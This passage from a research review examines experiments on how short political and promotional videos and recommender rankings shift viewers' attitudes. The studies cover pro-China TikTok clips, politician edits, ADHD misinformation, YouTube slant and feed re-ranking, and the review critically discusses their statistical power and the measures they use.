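Incerti and colleagues expected both kinds of pro-China video to make Americans like China more, with influencers' videos having the larger effect. To find the influencers, they searched TikTok for "#China" in February 2025. Of the roughly 23,000 accounts that turned up, they classified 204 as pro-China influencers. These accounts posted often about China, always portrayed it positively, and did not belong to known state media.

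The experiment used 67 influencer clips and 89 state-media clips, sampled to favor those with many views. The influencers showed things like high-speed trains, electric cars, luxury hotels and the Shenzhen skyline. The state-media clips came from outlets such as CGTN and from the Chinese embassy in the United States.

After four minutes on the TikTok clone, participants rated their opinion of China on a four-point scale from very favorable to very unfavorable. They also answered questions about China's economy, political system and culture, and the researchers combined the answers into three indices, each with a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the effect of being assigned each kind of feed rather than a placebo feed of nature or entertainment clips.

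| Outcome | Influencers, forced | Influencers, free choice | State media, forced | State media, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorability (points on a 4-point scale) | +0.17 | +0.21 | -0.09 | -0.09 |
| Economy (standard deviations) | +0.27 | +0.23 | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| Political system (standard deviations) | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.10 | 0.00 |
| Culture (standard deviations) | +0.24 | +0.13 | +0.05 | -0.03 |

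A rise of 0.21 points, or 7% of the scale's range, is equivalent to 21 in every 100 viewers moving up one step, for example from "somewhat unfavorable" to "somewhat favorable". All eight influencer effects were statistically significant and varied little with viewers' age, education or political orientation.

For state media, favorability dropped just as much in the forced group as in the free-choice group, but only the free-choice group's drop was clearly different from zero. The forced group had about a quarter as many people, so its estimate is less certain.

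Favorability shifted at least as much among people who could skip the influencer clips, and whose feeds also contained entertainment, as among people who had to watch only the assigned clips. Incerti and colleagues had predicted that forced viewing would shift opinions more than free choice.

### How much people watched, and what each minute did

Free-choice viewers did not avoid the China clips. On average they watched 28% of each influencer clip and 27% of each state-media clip, compared with 20% of each clip from the most popular entertainment accounts. Only nature videos had a higher average, at 34%. Viewers under 30 swiped away sooner, watching 19% of the influencer clips, compared with 32% among older viewers.

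The researchers expected viewers to skip state media more than influencers, but viewers watched both about equally. The opposite effects on favorability must therefore come from how people reacted to the clips.

Each extra minute of influencer clips raised favorability by about 0.1 points, and each extra minute of state media lowered it by about 0.05. Dividing the effects of assignment by these figures suggests that free-choice viewers watched China clips for roughly two of the four minutes.

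These rates can't be extrapolated to longer viewing. At 0.1 points per minute, an hour of influencer clips would raise favorability by 6 points on a scale 3 points wide. The effect already seems to level off in the forced group, whose members watched about four minutes of influencer clips and moved by 0.17 points, or roughly 0.04 per minute. The free-choice group's rate may also be higher because viewers who liked what they saw kept watching, and the per-minute method gives them more weight.

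Real feeds also contain far fewer of these clips. Incerti and colleagues found that even pro-China influencers appear relatively rarely on TikTok compared with non-political videos. A typical user might need days or weeks to see two minutes of such clips.

None of the feeds detectably changed how many people clicked through to the petition condemning the Tiananmen killings. The largest estimate was a rise of 2 percentage points among people made to watch influencer clips, which could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted this result. A clip about a family-friendly electric car may improve someone's view of China's economy without giving them a reason to rethink the killings.

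### How pro-China videos made China less popular

State media made viewers feel worse as well as less favorable. On a five-point scale, free-choice viewers were 0.26 points more upset and 0.37 points less inspired than the placebo group. Forced viewers were 0.44 points more upset. Viewers of influencer clips were no more upset than the placebo group, so even if nature clips cheered up the placebo group, that can't explain the difference.

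One possible explanation is the content of the clips. The state-media clips with the most negative estimates included a speech by China's ambassador about safeguarding Chinese interests, the foreign ministry's response to American tariffs, and Chinese soldiers marching in Moscow. These clips take China's side, but many criticize the United States or display Chinese power, which few Americans would find appealing. By contrast, the influencer clip with the most positive estimate gave reasons why China supposedly has no homelessness.

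However, estimates for single clips are not very reliable. Everyone saw several clips, so each clip's estimate also reflects the others they saw. A state-media clip of a policeman trying to control monkeys on a rural road had the most negative estimate, probably in part because of the clips shown with it or chance.

Viewers may also have distrusted the state-media clips because they were labeled as state media. Incerti and colleagues used real videos, so the messenger and the message changed together and the trial can't separate their effects. Showing the same travel clip with and without the label could separate them. Chinese influencers were about as persuasive as American and European ones, which suggests that viewers were not simply rejecting Chinese speakers.

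Viewers can also come to like a country less while becoming more open to its policies. In the forced group, state media increased support for trade and security cooperation with China by about 0.2 points, even as favorability appeared to fall. This result is tentative because it is not statistically significant under the stricter corrections for multiple tests.

Because of the backlash, labeling every state-media clip "pro-China" would correctly describe the feed's slant but wrongly predict the direction in which viewers' opinions moved. In the experiment by Du and colleagues, annotators rated how each clip portrayed its subject. Those ratings are probably a better guide than the poster's intentions, though even sincere praise can annoy people.

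### A week of partisan TikToks

The experiment most similar to the week-long one by Du and colleagues used party politics instead of historical figures and found no shift in attitudes. In *What Is the Effect of Political Influencers on TikTok?*, Alsharawy, Anstett and Landgrave (2026) randomly assigned students to watch Democratic-leaning, Republican-leaning or non-political videos (mostly of animals).

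Landgrave describes the trial in Colorado Arts and Sciences Magazine's *TikTok doesn't change minds—it changes moods*. The trial took place in 2023 at the University of Missouri, where students were about evenly split between the parties. The political clips were real TikToks that had been popular the previous week. Participants watched the assigned videos every day and otherwise used TikTok as usual.

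At the end, the researchers found no evidence that political attitudes had changed. But students who had watched political videos reported more sadness, anxiety and anger, whichever party the videos favored.

The headline's claim that TikTok "doesn't change minds" goes further than this null result allows. According to UTHealth Houston's *New Study Finds Viewing Political TikTok Influencers Can Increase Negative Emotional Affect*, the trial had 232 participants and lasted five days. If the three groups were equal in size, each had about 77 people:

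minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × √(2 / 77) ≈ 0.45 standard deviations

Adjusting for viewers' attitudes before the videos could lower the smallest effect that a trial with 77 people per group can reliably detect to about 0.32 standard deviations, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between answers before and after. The influencer clips in the China trial moved views of the Chinese economy by only 0.23 standard deviations. Without the adjustment, a trial with 77 people per group would miss an effect that small about 70% of the time.

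The trial had a better chance of detecting an effect when it compared the two political groups with each other. If Democratic videos moved viewers 0.23 standard deviations to the left and Republican ones moved them equally far to the right, the gap would be 0.46, and the trial would probably have found it. So the result is some evidence against large effects in both directions, but little evidence about small ones.

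There are also reasons to expect a small effect. Landgrave notes that because the clips were so short, influencers relied more on emotion than argument. Students may therefore have heard few reasons to change their minds. The clips probably covered whatever was in the news that week. A student might have watched one clip about abortion, another about guns and a third about student debt, whereas participants in the experiment by Du and colleagues watched six clips about each figure. Opinions on such issues may also take longer to change. In the trial by Chmel and colleagues, months of exposure to progressive-minded creators shifted policy attitudes to the left.

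The emotional effect is more convincing because the students were randomly assigned, but its cause is less clear. The comparison group watched animal videos for a week, which may have lifted its mood. A third group watching other clips, such as cooking or home repair, would help show how much of the difference came from political videos making people feel worse.

Landgrave speculates that years of emotionally negative videos could radicalize people indirectly, but acknowledges the trial can't prove this. Feeling sad or angry after political videos also differs from affective polarization.

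### Flattering clips of politicians

Videos can improve a politician's rating without making an argument. In *Thirst Traps and Quick Cuts*, Munger and Li (2025) tested "edits", short montages of a public figure set to dramatic music. Fans make many edits of film stars and footballers, and some people make them of politicians. A "thirst trap" edit presents its subject as sexy, and a "badass" edit presents him as powerful and intimidating.

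Dolan (2025) reports in *TikTok "edits" can reshape how voters see politicians, study suggests* that the experiment took place in June 2024, shortly before Joe Biden left the presidential race. After an attention check, 2,303 American adults remained. The treatment group watched one edit each of Biden, Donald Trump and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., while the control group watched edits of celebrities such as Cristiano Ronaldo. For Biden and Trump, viewers were randomly assigned to see one of the two styles.

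| Edit | Attractiveness (5-point scale) | Favorability (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Trump, badass | about +0.2 | +3.1 |
| Trump, thirst trap | about +0.2 | +2.2 |
| Biden, badass | about +0.1 | no significant change |
| Biden, thirst trap | about +0.35 | no significant change |

The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans, so the Trump edits did not appeal only to his supporters. But finding a politician more attractive was evidently not enough to make viewers like him more, since the Biden thirst trap had the largest effect on attractiveness and left his favorability about the same.

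Munger and Li suggest that the Trump edits were better made. The experiment used only two edits of each man, so it can't show whether the difference came from the videos or the politicians. Everyone in the treatment group saw flattering edits of both rivals, so their feed was one-sided about each politician but favored neither overall. A feed that praised Trump and ignored or mocked Biden might have had a different effect.

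*A policy-focused TikTok improved opinions of Kamala Harris* (Petrova, 2026) reports a trial of pro-Harris videos in which style had the opposite effect. A traditional, policy-focused ad improved voters' opinion of her, while trendier campaign clips did not, although they did encourage people to share them. A recommender that rewards sharing might therefore spread the clips that persuade least. The study also suggests that such videos may mobilize some voters without easily winning over people outside a candidate's base.

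The two results are compatible. Fans made the edits, presumably for spectacle, while a campaign made the trendy Harris clips, and voters may judge a candidate who tries to be cool differently from one whom other people portray as cool. *Should Candidates Campaign Like Influencers?* (Sui, 2026) provides some evidence for this. The study used AI-generated videos to keep a candidate's face, voice and message the same while varying the visual style and how personally the candidate addressed viewers. Neither an influencer's informal look nor a more personal script made viewers feel closer to the candidate, and both made the candidate seem less competent. Like the state-media clips about China, these videos portrayed their subject favorably but hurt its image, though the harm Sui found was to perceived competence, not overall favorability.

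### False claims about ADHD

Videos about a medical condition can change what people believe about it without changing how they feel about those who have it. In *Misinformation mayhem*, Schiros, Bowman and Antshel (2025) tested videos about attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) on 490 students at Syracuse University. None had been diagnosed with ADHD, but all reported at least two frequent symptoms.

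Each student watched about 12 minutes of TikTok-style videos containing false claims about ADHD, accurate information about it, or advice about sleep. The researchers made the videos themselves and used the same presenter throughout. This avoids a problem in the China trial, where both the message and the people on screen differed.

Students judged 14 statements about ADHD as true or false before and after watching the videos. The average number of correct answers fell from 10.0 to 8.7 in the misinformation group, rose from 10.0 to 10.5 after accurate videos, and hardly changed after videos about sleep.

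The misinformation group also ended up much more confident in its answers than the sleep group, and about as confident as the group that had learned the facts. Students rated the presenter as slightly more expert in the false videos than in the accurate ones. Those who had been misled could not have recognized it from their confidence or their impression of the presenter.

Students who saw misinformation also had stronger intentions to seek treatment than the sleep group. The difference was about 0.4 standard deviations for evidence-based treatments, such as stimulant medication, and 0.3 for others, such as changes in diet. But the accurate group fell in between and did not differ significantly from either, so some of the increase may come from simply hearing about ADHD, especially among students who recognized the symptoms in themselves.

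The videos had no detectable effect on stigma, the outcome closest to a sentiment judgment. With about 160 people per group, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 0.3 standard deviations or more. The false videos misinformed viewers about symptoms and treatments but were not meant to attack or defend people with ADHD, so there was little reason to expect stigma to change.

### One minute of video about a draft law

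Short videos can also change whether people speak up, at least when the videos concern the decision being made. Fisman, Li and Miao (2026) tested this in *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*. In September 2023, China's legislature invited anonymous comments on a law that would punish actions "harming national sentiments", including wearing certain clothes or symbols. During the comment period, the researchers randomly assigned 2,122 people to watch about a minute of real Douyin clips that supported the law, criticized it, or did both, or to a control group that saw no video.

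Participants could then write a comment, which the researchers promised to submit to the legislature. Among those who saw no video, 11.4% wrote against the law and 5.6% wrote in favor.

| Videos | Change in comments against the law (percentage points) | Change in comments for the law (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalist, emotional | -7.1 | +8.1 |
| Nationalist, calm | -2.3 | -0.5 |
| Critical, emotional | +2.0 | -0.6 |
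| Critical, calm | +11.4 | -0.2 |
| One of each side | +0.3 | +0.2 |

Only the emotional nationalist videos and the calm critical ones had clear effects. Fisman and colleagues suggest that calm criticism seemed more credible, while emotional nationalism created social pressure. But the trial apparently used just one clip of each kind, so the effects might be due more to the particular clips than to their tone.

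One clip from each side left the number of comments almost unchanged. This supports the idea that mixing in opposing views can offset a one-sided feed, although the estimate has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. Viewers on the real platforms were unlikely to get such a mix, since the researchers estimate that about 90% of the views of the 50 leading videos on the law went to videos that supported it.

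After watching a nationalist video, someone may still oppose the law but not say so in a comment. The researchers therefore asked whether participants considered people who proposed amendments unpatriotic, and whether they thought others did. Nationalist videos made viewers themselves somewhat less tolerant of critics, by 0.6 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and raised their estimate of other people's intolerance by 1.1 points.

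Fisman and colleagues argue that this perceived intolerance is the main reason the nationalist videos reduced opposing comments. In a second sample of about 530 people, they showed the same clips and then told viewers how tolerant others really were. The emotional clip's effect on opposing comments was -1.2 percentage points, compared with -4.6 in the corresponding analysis of the first sample.

The evidence does not firmly support the researchers' conclusion that the correction removed the effect completely. Both estimates are imprecise, and their difference of 3.4 points has a standard error of about 4, so it could easily be due to chance. In the main sample, the two ratings of intolerance together explained only about 40% of the emotional clip's effect.

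Fear of punishment could also explain the drop in opposing comments. The team tested this by asking people how many statements on a list they agreed with, without asking which ones. Some people got a longer list that included sensitive items such as "Government will punish dissenters". The two groups' answers were similar enough to rule out that more than 20% of people agreed with the added items. But the nationalist videos reduced opposing comments by about 5 percentage points overall, so fear among a small minority could still explain the drop. Comments were anonymous, which makes this explanation less likely but still possible.

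### Did the subject make a difference?

The contrast between the China trial and the party trial may come from their size, since the party trial was much smaller. Opinions about a foreign country could also be easier to shift than opinions about a party, because most Americans know less about China than about Democrats and Republicans. The averaging theory would predict this, since it gives more weight to a long-held opinion. However, a single montage raised Trump's rating by two or three points out of 100, even though he was already one of the most familiar people in the world.

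How closely the survey question matched the videos seems to be a better guide:

| Subject | Study | Clear change | No clear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Incerti and colleagues | Favorability, views of the economy | Clicking on a petition about 1989 |
| Political parties | Alsharawy and colleagues | Sadness, anxiety, anger | Political attitudes |
| Trump and Biden | Munger and Li | Attractiveness of both, favorability of Trump | Favorability of Biden |
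| Harris | Petrova | Favorability after a policy ad | Favorability after trendy clips |
| ADHD | Schiros and colleagues | Knowledge, confidence, intentions | Stigma |
| A draft law | Fisman and colleagues | Comments on that law | Comments after videos from both sides |

Influencers who showed off Chinese technology changed viewers' opinions of the economy more than their opinions of the political system. False statements about ADHD changed viewers' answers to questions about those statements, but not their feelings about patients. The two trials that recorded political actions fit this pattern too. Videos about a draft law affected comments on that law, while videos about Chinese cities and cars did not affect responses to a petition about a massacre. The difference in effort may also have contributed, since the petition required people to follow a link, while the researchers in China submitted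 participants' comments for them.

The pattern has exceptions, such as the Biden edits. The trials differed in their videos, viewers and length as well as their subjects, so they can't show whether the subject itself matters. Researchers could test this by showing the same people matched clips about a familiar and an unfamiliar politician, with the same script and presenter, and asking the same question about both.

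## Does tilting the recommendations polarize viewers?

A moderate tilt in the recommendations changes what people watch but has little immediate effect on their political opinions, according to four experiments by Liu and colleagues on an imitation of YouTube. Other researchers reordered the videos on a similar imitation and reported much larger shifts, but their participants were Americans choosing between two Australian politicians they had only just read about.

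### Three to one against two to two

Liu and colleagues recruited 8,883 Americans for four studies between 2021 and 2024. Study 1 was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage. Opinions on gun control divide sharply along party lines, so the researchers expected persuasion to be harder on that issue than on the minimum wage.

In Studies 1 to 3, everyone began with an assigned video that took one side. After at least 30 seconds, they could skip to the end and pick the next video. They watched up to five videos, for 23 minutes on average. The recommendations came from YouTube, but the researchers rearranged them to create the slanted (three to one) and balanced (two to two) mixes.

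The researchers divided participants into liberals, moderates and conservatives based on a survey a week earlier. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with a liberal or conservative one at random. Afterwards, everyone answered five or eight questions about the policy, and the researchers averaged the answers into an index from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

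The slanted recommender changed what people watched. Among conservatives, it lowered the share of liberal videos by 12 percentage points, about as much as if they had clicked at random. Among liberals, it raised that share by only 6 points. Both groups also chose like-minded videos 4 to 5 percentage points more often than they would have by clicking at random.

The tilt also sometimes affected how long people watched. With the slanted recommender, moderates who started with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer in Study 3, while those who started with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less in Study 1. Liu and colleagues suggest that the "moderates" in their sample leaned somewhat liberal, so a run of conservative videos may have put them off.

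### Two small shifts in twelve comparisons

Studies 1 to 3 each compared the two recommenders in four groups: liberals, conservatives, moderates who started with a liberal video, and moderates who started with a conservative one. In ten of these twelve comparisons, the slanted recommender had no significant effect on policy attitudes.

Both exceptions were in Study 3. With the slanted recommender, conservatives ended up 0.03 more conservative on the index (0.12 points on a scale from 1 to 5), and moderates who started with a conservative video ended up 0.05 more conservative (0.20 points). The shift among conservatives is issue polarization, because they moved further towards their own end, but the shift among moderates may not be, since people who start slightly liberal move towards the middle when they become more conservative.

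Chance alone is not very likely to explain these exceptions, because both remained significant after correction for multiple tests. But Study 2 covered the same issue and found neither. Study 3 may have been better able to detect small effects because its analysis included 2,715 people, compared with 1,679 in Study 2 and 1,650 in Study 1. Studies 1 and 2 recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and excluded about a third of them for taking part repeatedly or not engaging at all. Study 3 recruited through the polling company YouGov and excluded only 4%.

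The three studies had minimum detectable effects of 0.02 to 0.04, so they probably did not miss a large effect in any of the groups. They also detected no effect on affective polarization or trust in the media. The researchers compared people by age, education, political interest and YouTube use and did not find a more susceptible group, although they acknowledge that they could have missed a small one.

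*Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), an early version covering the first three studies, lists an unrestricted grant from Meta among its funding. Meta's platforms rely on recommenders, so the company benefits from results like these. However, the researchers preregistered the experiments, which limited their freedom to choose a convenient analysis afterwards.

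### Why the first video mattered more

Among moderates with the slanted recommender, those who started with a conservative video ended up more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. With the balanced recommender, the first video made no discernible difference. Liu and colleagues report that the first video's estimated effects were two or three times as large as the smallest recommender effect each study could reliably detect. They argue that the experiments could therefore have detected a recommender effect if there had been one.

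But the two comparisons are not equally strong tests, because changing the first video makes a much bigger difference to what people watch. The table shows the average share of conservative videos for someone who watches all five and clicks at random.

| Comparison | Conservative share in one group | Conservative share in the other | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted or balanced recommender, after a conservative first video | 69.4% | 60% | 9.4 |
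| Conservative or liberal first video, balanced recommender | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Conservative or liberal first video, slanted recommender | 69.4% | 30.6% | 38.8 |

The gap in the last row is about four times as large as in the first. Suppose the effect on opinions is proportional to the gap, and the first video and the slanted recommender together have two or three times the smallest effect the studies could detect. The recommender alone should then have only half to three quarters of that smallest effect, which the studies would often miss. So the mostly null results are compatible with videos that do persuade people, as long as the recommender changes only about one video in ten.

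This calculation is rough, because people don't click at random and the first video may make a stronger impression than later ones. Still, it shows that the slant in these experiments was fairly mild, since one click on an opposing video was enough to reverse it. By comparison, the TikTok accounts that Pecher and colleagues trained on one side of US politics received only occasional videos from the other side.

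### Brief exposure and settled issues

The most common objection to these null results is that 23 minutes is too short to radicalize anyone. Liu and colleagues reply that their sessions were long for an experiment. They reviewed a decade of comparable studies published in *PNAS* and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. In one of these studies, videos averaging 52 seconds changed attitudes on immigration and welfare, subjects on which many people also have firm views.

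This is a good answer to the claim that 23 minutes is too short to change any opinions. It doesn't show what months of viewing would do, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Also, many short experiments compare a persuasive message with no message, which is a greater contrast than between the two recommenders.

Gun control and the minimum wage are also issues Americans have heard about for years. The averaging formula predicts small shifts in such cases because long-held opinions have a lot of weight. Both exceptions concerned the minimum wage, the less partisan issue, which fits this prediction, but two results from one study are weak evidence. The researchers acknowledge that opinions on less prominent subjects may be easier to change.

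Another limitation is that the recommendations did not depend on a participant's viewing history. The experiment changed how many videos came from each side, but a real recommender might also learn which conservative videos a particular person finds convincing and offer more like them.

### Feeds that become more extreme

Study 4 tested whether a "rabbit hole", a series of recommendations that leads from ordinary political videos to extreme ones, polarizes viewers. In a 2018 newspaper article, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote that YouTube's recommender "appears to constantly up the stakes" in this way. Liu and colleagues did not find this pattern in the recommendations they collected. When they measured extremity from the transcripts, extreme videos led to slightly more moderate ones, so they had to construct the increasingly extreme series themselves.

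In Study 4, the researchers recruited 1,032 people and showed them fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage. Some sequences stayed equally extreme throughout, while others became more extreme. Liberals and conservatives got a sequence from their own side. Moderates got one of four, either liberal or conservative and either constant or increasingly extreme. Participants didn't choose what came next, which the researchers compare to autoplay or YouTube Shorts. This study is the closest of the four to a short-video feed, although people on Shorts can swipe away and the recommender learns from their swipes.

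Increasing the videos' extremity had no detectable effect on anyone's policy attitudes. Which side the videos took had a modest effect on moderates, larger than the effect of the first video in the earlier studies. The amount of one-sided material may explain the difference, because here one group watched only liberal videos and another only conservative ones.

The null result for rabbit holes is less informative than the results of Studies 1 to 3 because the groups were smaller. If the three political groups were equal in size, about 172 people saw each kind of sequence among liberals and among conservatives, and about 86 among moderates. By the formula used earlier, assuming a correlation of 0.7 between answers before and after viewing, the study could reliably detect effects of about 0.2 standard deviations or larger for liberals and conservatives, and about 0.3 or larger for moderates.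 People answered both surveys in one session, so their answers may have been more strongly correlated than that, in which case the study could detect smaller effects.

Almost 90% of participants said they had learned something new, for instance about automation or the effects on businesses. They reported learning about as much from constant sequences as from increasing ones. Viewers can evidently learn about an issue without adopting a more extreme opinion, at least by the end of the session.

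### The same forty videos in a different order

Epstein and Flores (2024), in *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, reached a far more alarming conclusion. They built a YouTube simulator called DoodleTube and asked 1,450 American voters to choose between Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the rivals in Australia's 2019 election. Participants read a biography of each man, about 120 words long, and stated their preference, then watched videos for 10 to 15 minutes and stated it again.

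All participants had access to the same 40 videos. In one group, the list began with videos that favored Morrison, followed by neutral ones and then those that favored Shorten. Another group got the reverse order, and in a control group the two sides alternated. When a video ended, the next one on the list started automatically unless the participant picked another. These suggested videos made up 57% of what people watched in the first experiment and 61% in the second.

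The experiment varied only the order of the 40 videos, but few people would reach the end of the list in 15 minutes. Most participants in the biased groups therefore probably watched a much more one-sided feed than the one from Liu and colleagues' slanted recommender.

The average preference moved about 2 points towards the favored candidate on an 11-point scale with 5 at each end and 0 in the middle. That is a fifth of the scale's range, or roughly 0.7 standard deviations. The control group drifted towards Shorten by 0.4 points in the first experiment and 0.8 in the second. This drift largely cancels out when the two orders are averaged, because it weakens the effect of the pro-Morrison order and strengthens that of the pro-Shorten order.

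In the first experiment, 33% of people in the biased groups complained of bias when asked whether anything had bothered them. In the second, Epstein and Flores put two videos favoring the other candidate in second and third place. Only 14.6% complained, but preferences shifted just as much. Some people may have noticed the bias without being bothered by it, so the shares who noticed are probably higher.

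### How 25 extra supporters become 50%

The figures that Epstein and Flores emphasize are larger still. They report that voting preferences shifted by 51.5% in the first experiment and 65.6% in the second. These numbers come from a measure called "vote manipulation power" (VMP), which is based on a question that forces participants to pick one of the two candidates:

VMP = (p′ − p) / p × 100

Here p is the number of people who chose the favored candidate before seeing the biased content, and p′ is the number afterwards. If 50 out of 100 people support a candidate at first and 75 do so later, the VMP is 50%, although only 25% of the group changed sides. The same number of new supporters can produce very different values:

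| Supporters before, out of 100 | Supporters after | New supporters | VMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 25 | 100% |
| 50 | 75 | 25 | 50% |
| 70 | 95 | 25 | 36% |

When a group starts out evenly split, the VMP equals the favored candidate's winning margin. In the middle row, for example, the candidate wins by 75 votes to 25, a margin of 50 points. If the participants who saw biased orders were evenly split at first, a VMP of 51.5% means that about 26 in 100 switched to the favored candidate, and 65.6% means that about 33 in 100 did. Readers may mistake these percentages for the share of voters who changed their minds.

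The VMP is also an unsteady measure. It rose from 51.5% to 65.6% between the two experiments, although the shift on the 11-point scale was almost identical, at 1.95 and 1.97 points. A forced choice counts even a slight preference as a full vote, so the VMP depends heavily on how many people start near the middle.

In *Watching the watchers*, Zweig criticized the same measure when Epstein used it in an earlier study of search results. In one experiment, 34 people saw results favoring candidate A, and A's supporters among them rose from 8 to 22. Another 34 saw results favoring B, and B's supporters rose only from 23 to 24. Across both groups, the number of people supporting the favored candidate rose from 31 to 46, a VMP of 48%. But the net gain of 15 was only 22% of the 68 participants, and A received 14 of the 15.

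Zweig objects that a real platform could favor only one candidate at a time, so the combined figure describes neither case. In the same study, Indian voters in a real election also saw biased search results. They knew their candidates, and the results moved only 2 to 4% of them.

### Voters who had just met the candidates

Epstein and Flores used an Australian election, which made it easy to find people without an opinion. They excluded anyone who rated their familiarity with either candidate above 3 out of 10. Participants therefore based their first stated preference mostly on two short paragraphs, and the videos then supplied most of what they knew.

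In the averaging formula, such an opinion has very little weight, so even a few videos can move it a long way. This need not mean that viewers were gullible, because the researchers told them to use the videos to decide how to vote, and someone who has seen mainly praise of Morrison and criticism of Shorten has some reason to pick Morrison. Viewers would go wrong by forgetting about the videos further down the list.

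Epstein and Flores acknowledge that their participants were not typical voters, and they expect little or no effect on people with strong opinions. But some local elections resemble the experiment, because a voter may know nothing about the candidates until a few clips appear the week before the vote. The results are more relevant to those elections than to a presidential race.

Another limitation is that the researchers collected participants' final answers immediately after the videos and never followed up. Liu and colleagues also surveyed people immediately, but the timing affects the two sets of results differently. If the effects of videos fade, an early survey makes a null result more convincing, because the effect had no time to disappear, but it makes a large effect less convincing as a forecast of how people would vote weeks later.

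### More exposures, smaller steps

In *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) tested whether similar bias has a larger effect when people encounter it three times. Their three experiments, with 1,488 participants in total, imitated Google search, X and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, and none used videos. In the X experiment, for example, each round consisted of 14 posts, including two negative news alerts about the same candidate.

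| Simulated platform | Candidates | VMP after one, two and three rounds | Shift on the 11-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search | Clinton and Trump | 14.3%, 20.2%, 22.6% | 0.40, 0.58, 0.60 |
| X | Morrison and Shorten | 49.7%, 61.8%, 69.1% | 1.83, 2.31, 2.64 |
| Alexa | Morrison and Shorten | 72.1%, 91.2%, 98.6% | 2.08, 2.81, 3.18 |

Each round of biased content added less to the effect than the one before. In the search experiment, the first round moved preferences by 0.40 points, the second by another 0.18 and the third by only 0.02. If this pattern continued, hundreds of rounds would have little more effect than three. Epstein and colleagues, however, describe the effect of repetition as additive and suggest that it could be much greater in real life, where people may see biased content hundreds of times.

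The VMP on the forced-choice question in the Alexa experiment was 98.6%. If the groups started out evenly split, about 99 in 100 people ended up choosing the favored candidate after hearing just six answers, which suggests that their original preferences were weak.

The 2016 search experiment used voters who were undecided between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump but rated their familiarity with both at about 8 out of 10. Its smaller effects support the idea that familiarity protects people. But the experiments also differed in platform and kind of content, so familiarity may not be the whole explanation. A cleaner test would show the same kind of content about both pairs of candidates.

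In all three experiments, ratings of the disfavored candidate fell more than ratings of the favored one rose. After three rounds of search, people's overall impression of the disfavored candidate had fallen by 0.81 points on a 10-point scale, while their impression of the favored one had risen by 0.16. Epstein and colleagues suggest negativity bias as the reason. Averaging alone would not predict this result, because Clinton and Trump both started at about 4, below the middle of the scale, which left more room for ratings to rise than to fall. But the critical pages may also have been more negative than the favorable ones were positive.

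Another weakness is that the researchers did not preregister these experiments. Participants in the repeated rounds also answered the same questions about the same two candidates four times, so some may have worked out what the study was about and answered accordingly.

### Negative news and time spent reading

A recommender can also favor a tone instead of a side. Ludwig, Grote and colleagues (2023), in *Divided by the Algorithm?*, tested this with 750 people in Germany, using written news articles about refugees and migration. Participants picked one of six recommended articles, read it, and then picked from six new ones, until they had read four articles.

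One group got random articles. A second got articles similar to those they had already read. For the other two groups, the recommender also considered each article's sentiment, which a language model had rated from -1 (negative) to 1 (positive):

score in the negative feed = similarity × negativity

score in the balanced feed = similarity × (1 − |sentiment|)

Negativity is the sentiment rating, reversed and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The balanced feed therefore favored articles with neutral or mixed wording rather than a balance of political views. Neither feed was designed to be one-sided about migration, since an angry article can attack refugees or the people who mistreat them.

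Compared with random articles, none of the three recommenders had a significant overall effect on how far apart people rated the German parties, how extreme their views on migration were, or how divided they believed the country to be.

Differences appeared only when Ludwig and colleagues took reading time into account. Among people who read for longer, those with the negative feed had higher affective polarization than those with random articles. Among people who read quickly, those with the negative feed had lower affective polarization. Compared with random articles, longer reading of the balanced feed was associated with less extreme views on migration.

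The researchers conclude that negative news polarizes people who read it thoroughly. That may be true, but they did not randomly assign reading time, so people who read angry articles to the end may have disliked the other parties more to begin with. The researchers can't check this because they did not measure polarization beforehand. Part of the contrast also comes from the comparison group, in which people who spent longer on random articles were less affectively polarized.

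Chance is another possible explanation. The team tested for a link between reading time and polarization twelve times, once for each combination of three recommenders and four measures of polarization, and two of the results were significant. If no link were real and the tests were independent, two or more would still be significant about 12% of the time. To find out whether reading time matters, researchers would have to assign some people to read for five minutes and others for twenty, with the same kind of feed.

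## What happens when the ranking of people's own feeds is changed?

Changing the ranking of people's own feeds shifted attitudes slightly in some trials and had no detectable effect in others. Most of these trials took place on X, Facebook and Reddit, where feeds are largely text and images, so they provide only indirect evidence about short video. In the two trials with results from short-video apps, switching personalization off had no detectable effect on polarization, but both could have missed a small one.

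These trials are an imperfect guide to short-video feeds, partly because the re-ranking software rated posts by their text, while a video's creator can attack someone through music or editing alone. Feeds on X also depend heavily on the accounts people follow, whereas TikTok's For You feed depends more on what they have watched.

### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to test changes to Facebook and Instagram. One experiment replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this substantially changed the political content people saw and made them less engaged, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. Another experiment made Facebook feeds less one-sided by demoting posts from like-minded sources.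 *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists this among several changes that had no detectable effect.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

A later ten-day trial with 1,256 people on X targeted hostility instead of viewpoint and did find an effect. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) describe the trial in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* and later published it as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

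A language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for political violence. Posts with at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days with normal feeds, the researchers altered some participants' feeds for a week. In one experiment, they moved hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, they added hostile posts from other participants' feeds. They describe these added posts as aligned with the recipient's attitudes.

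| Measure, compared with the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
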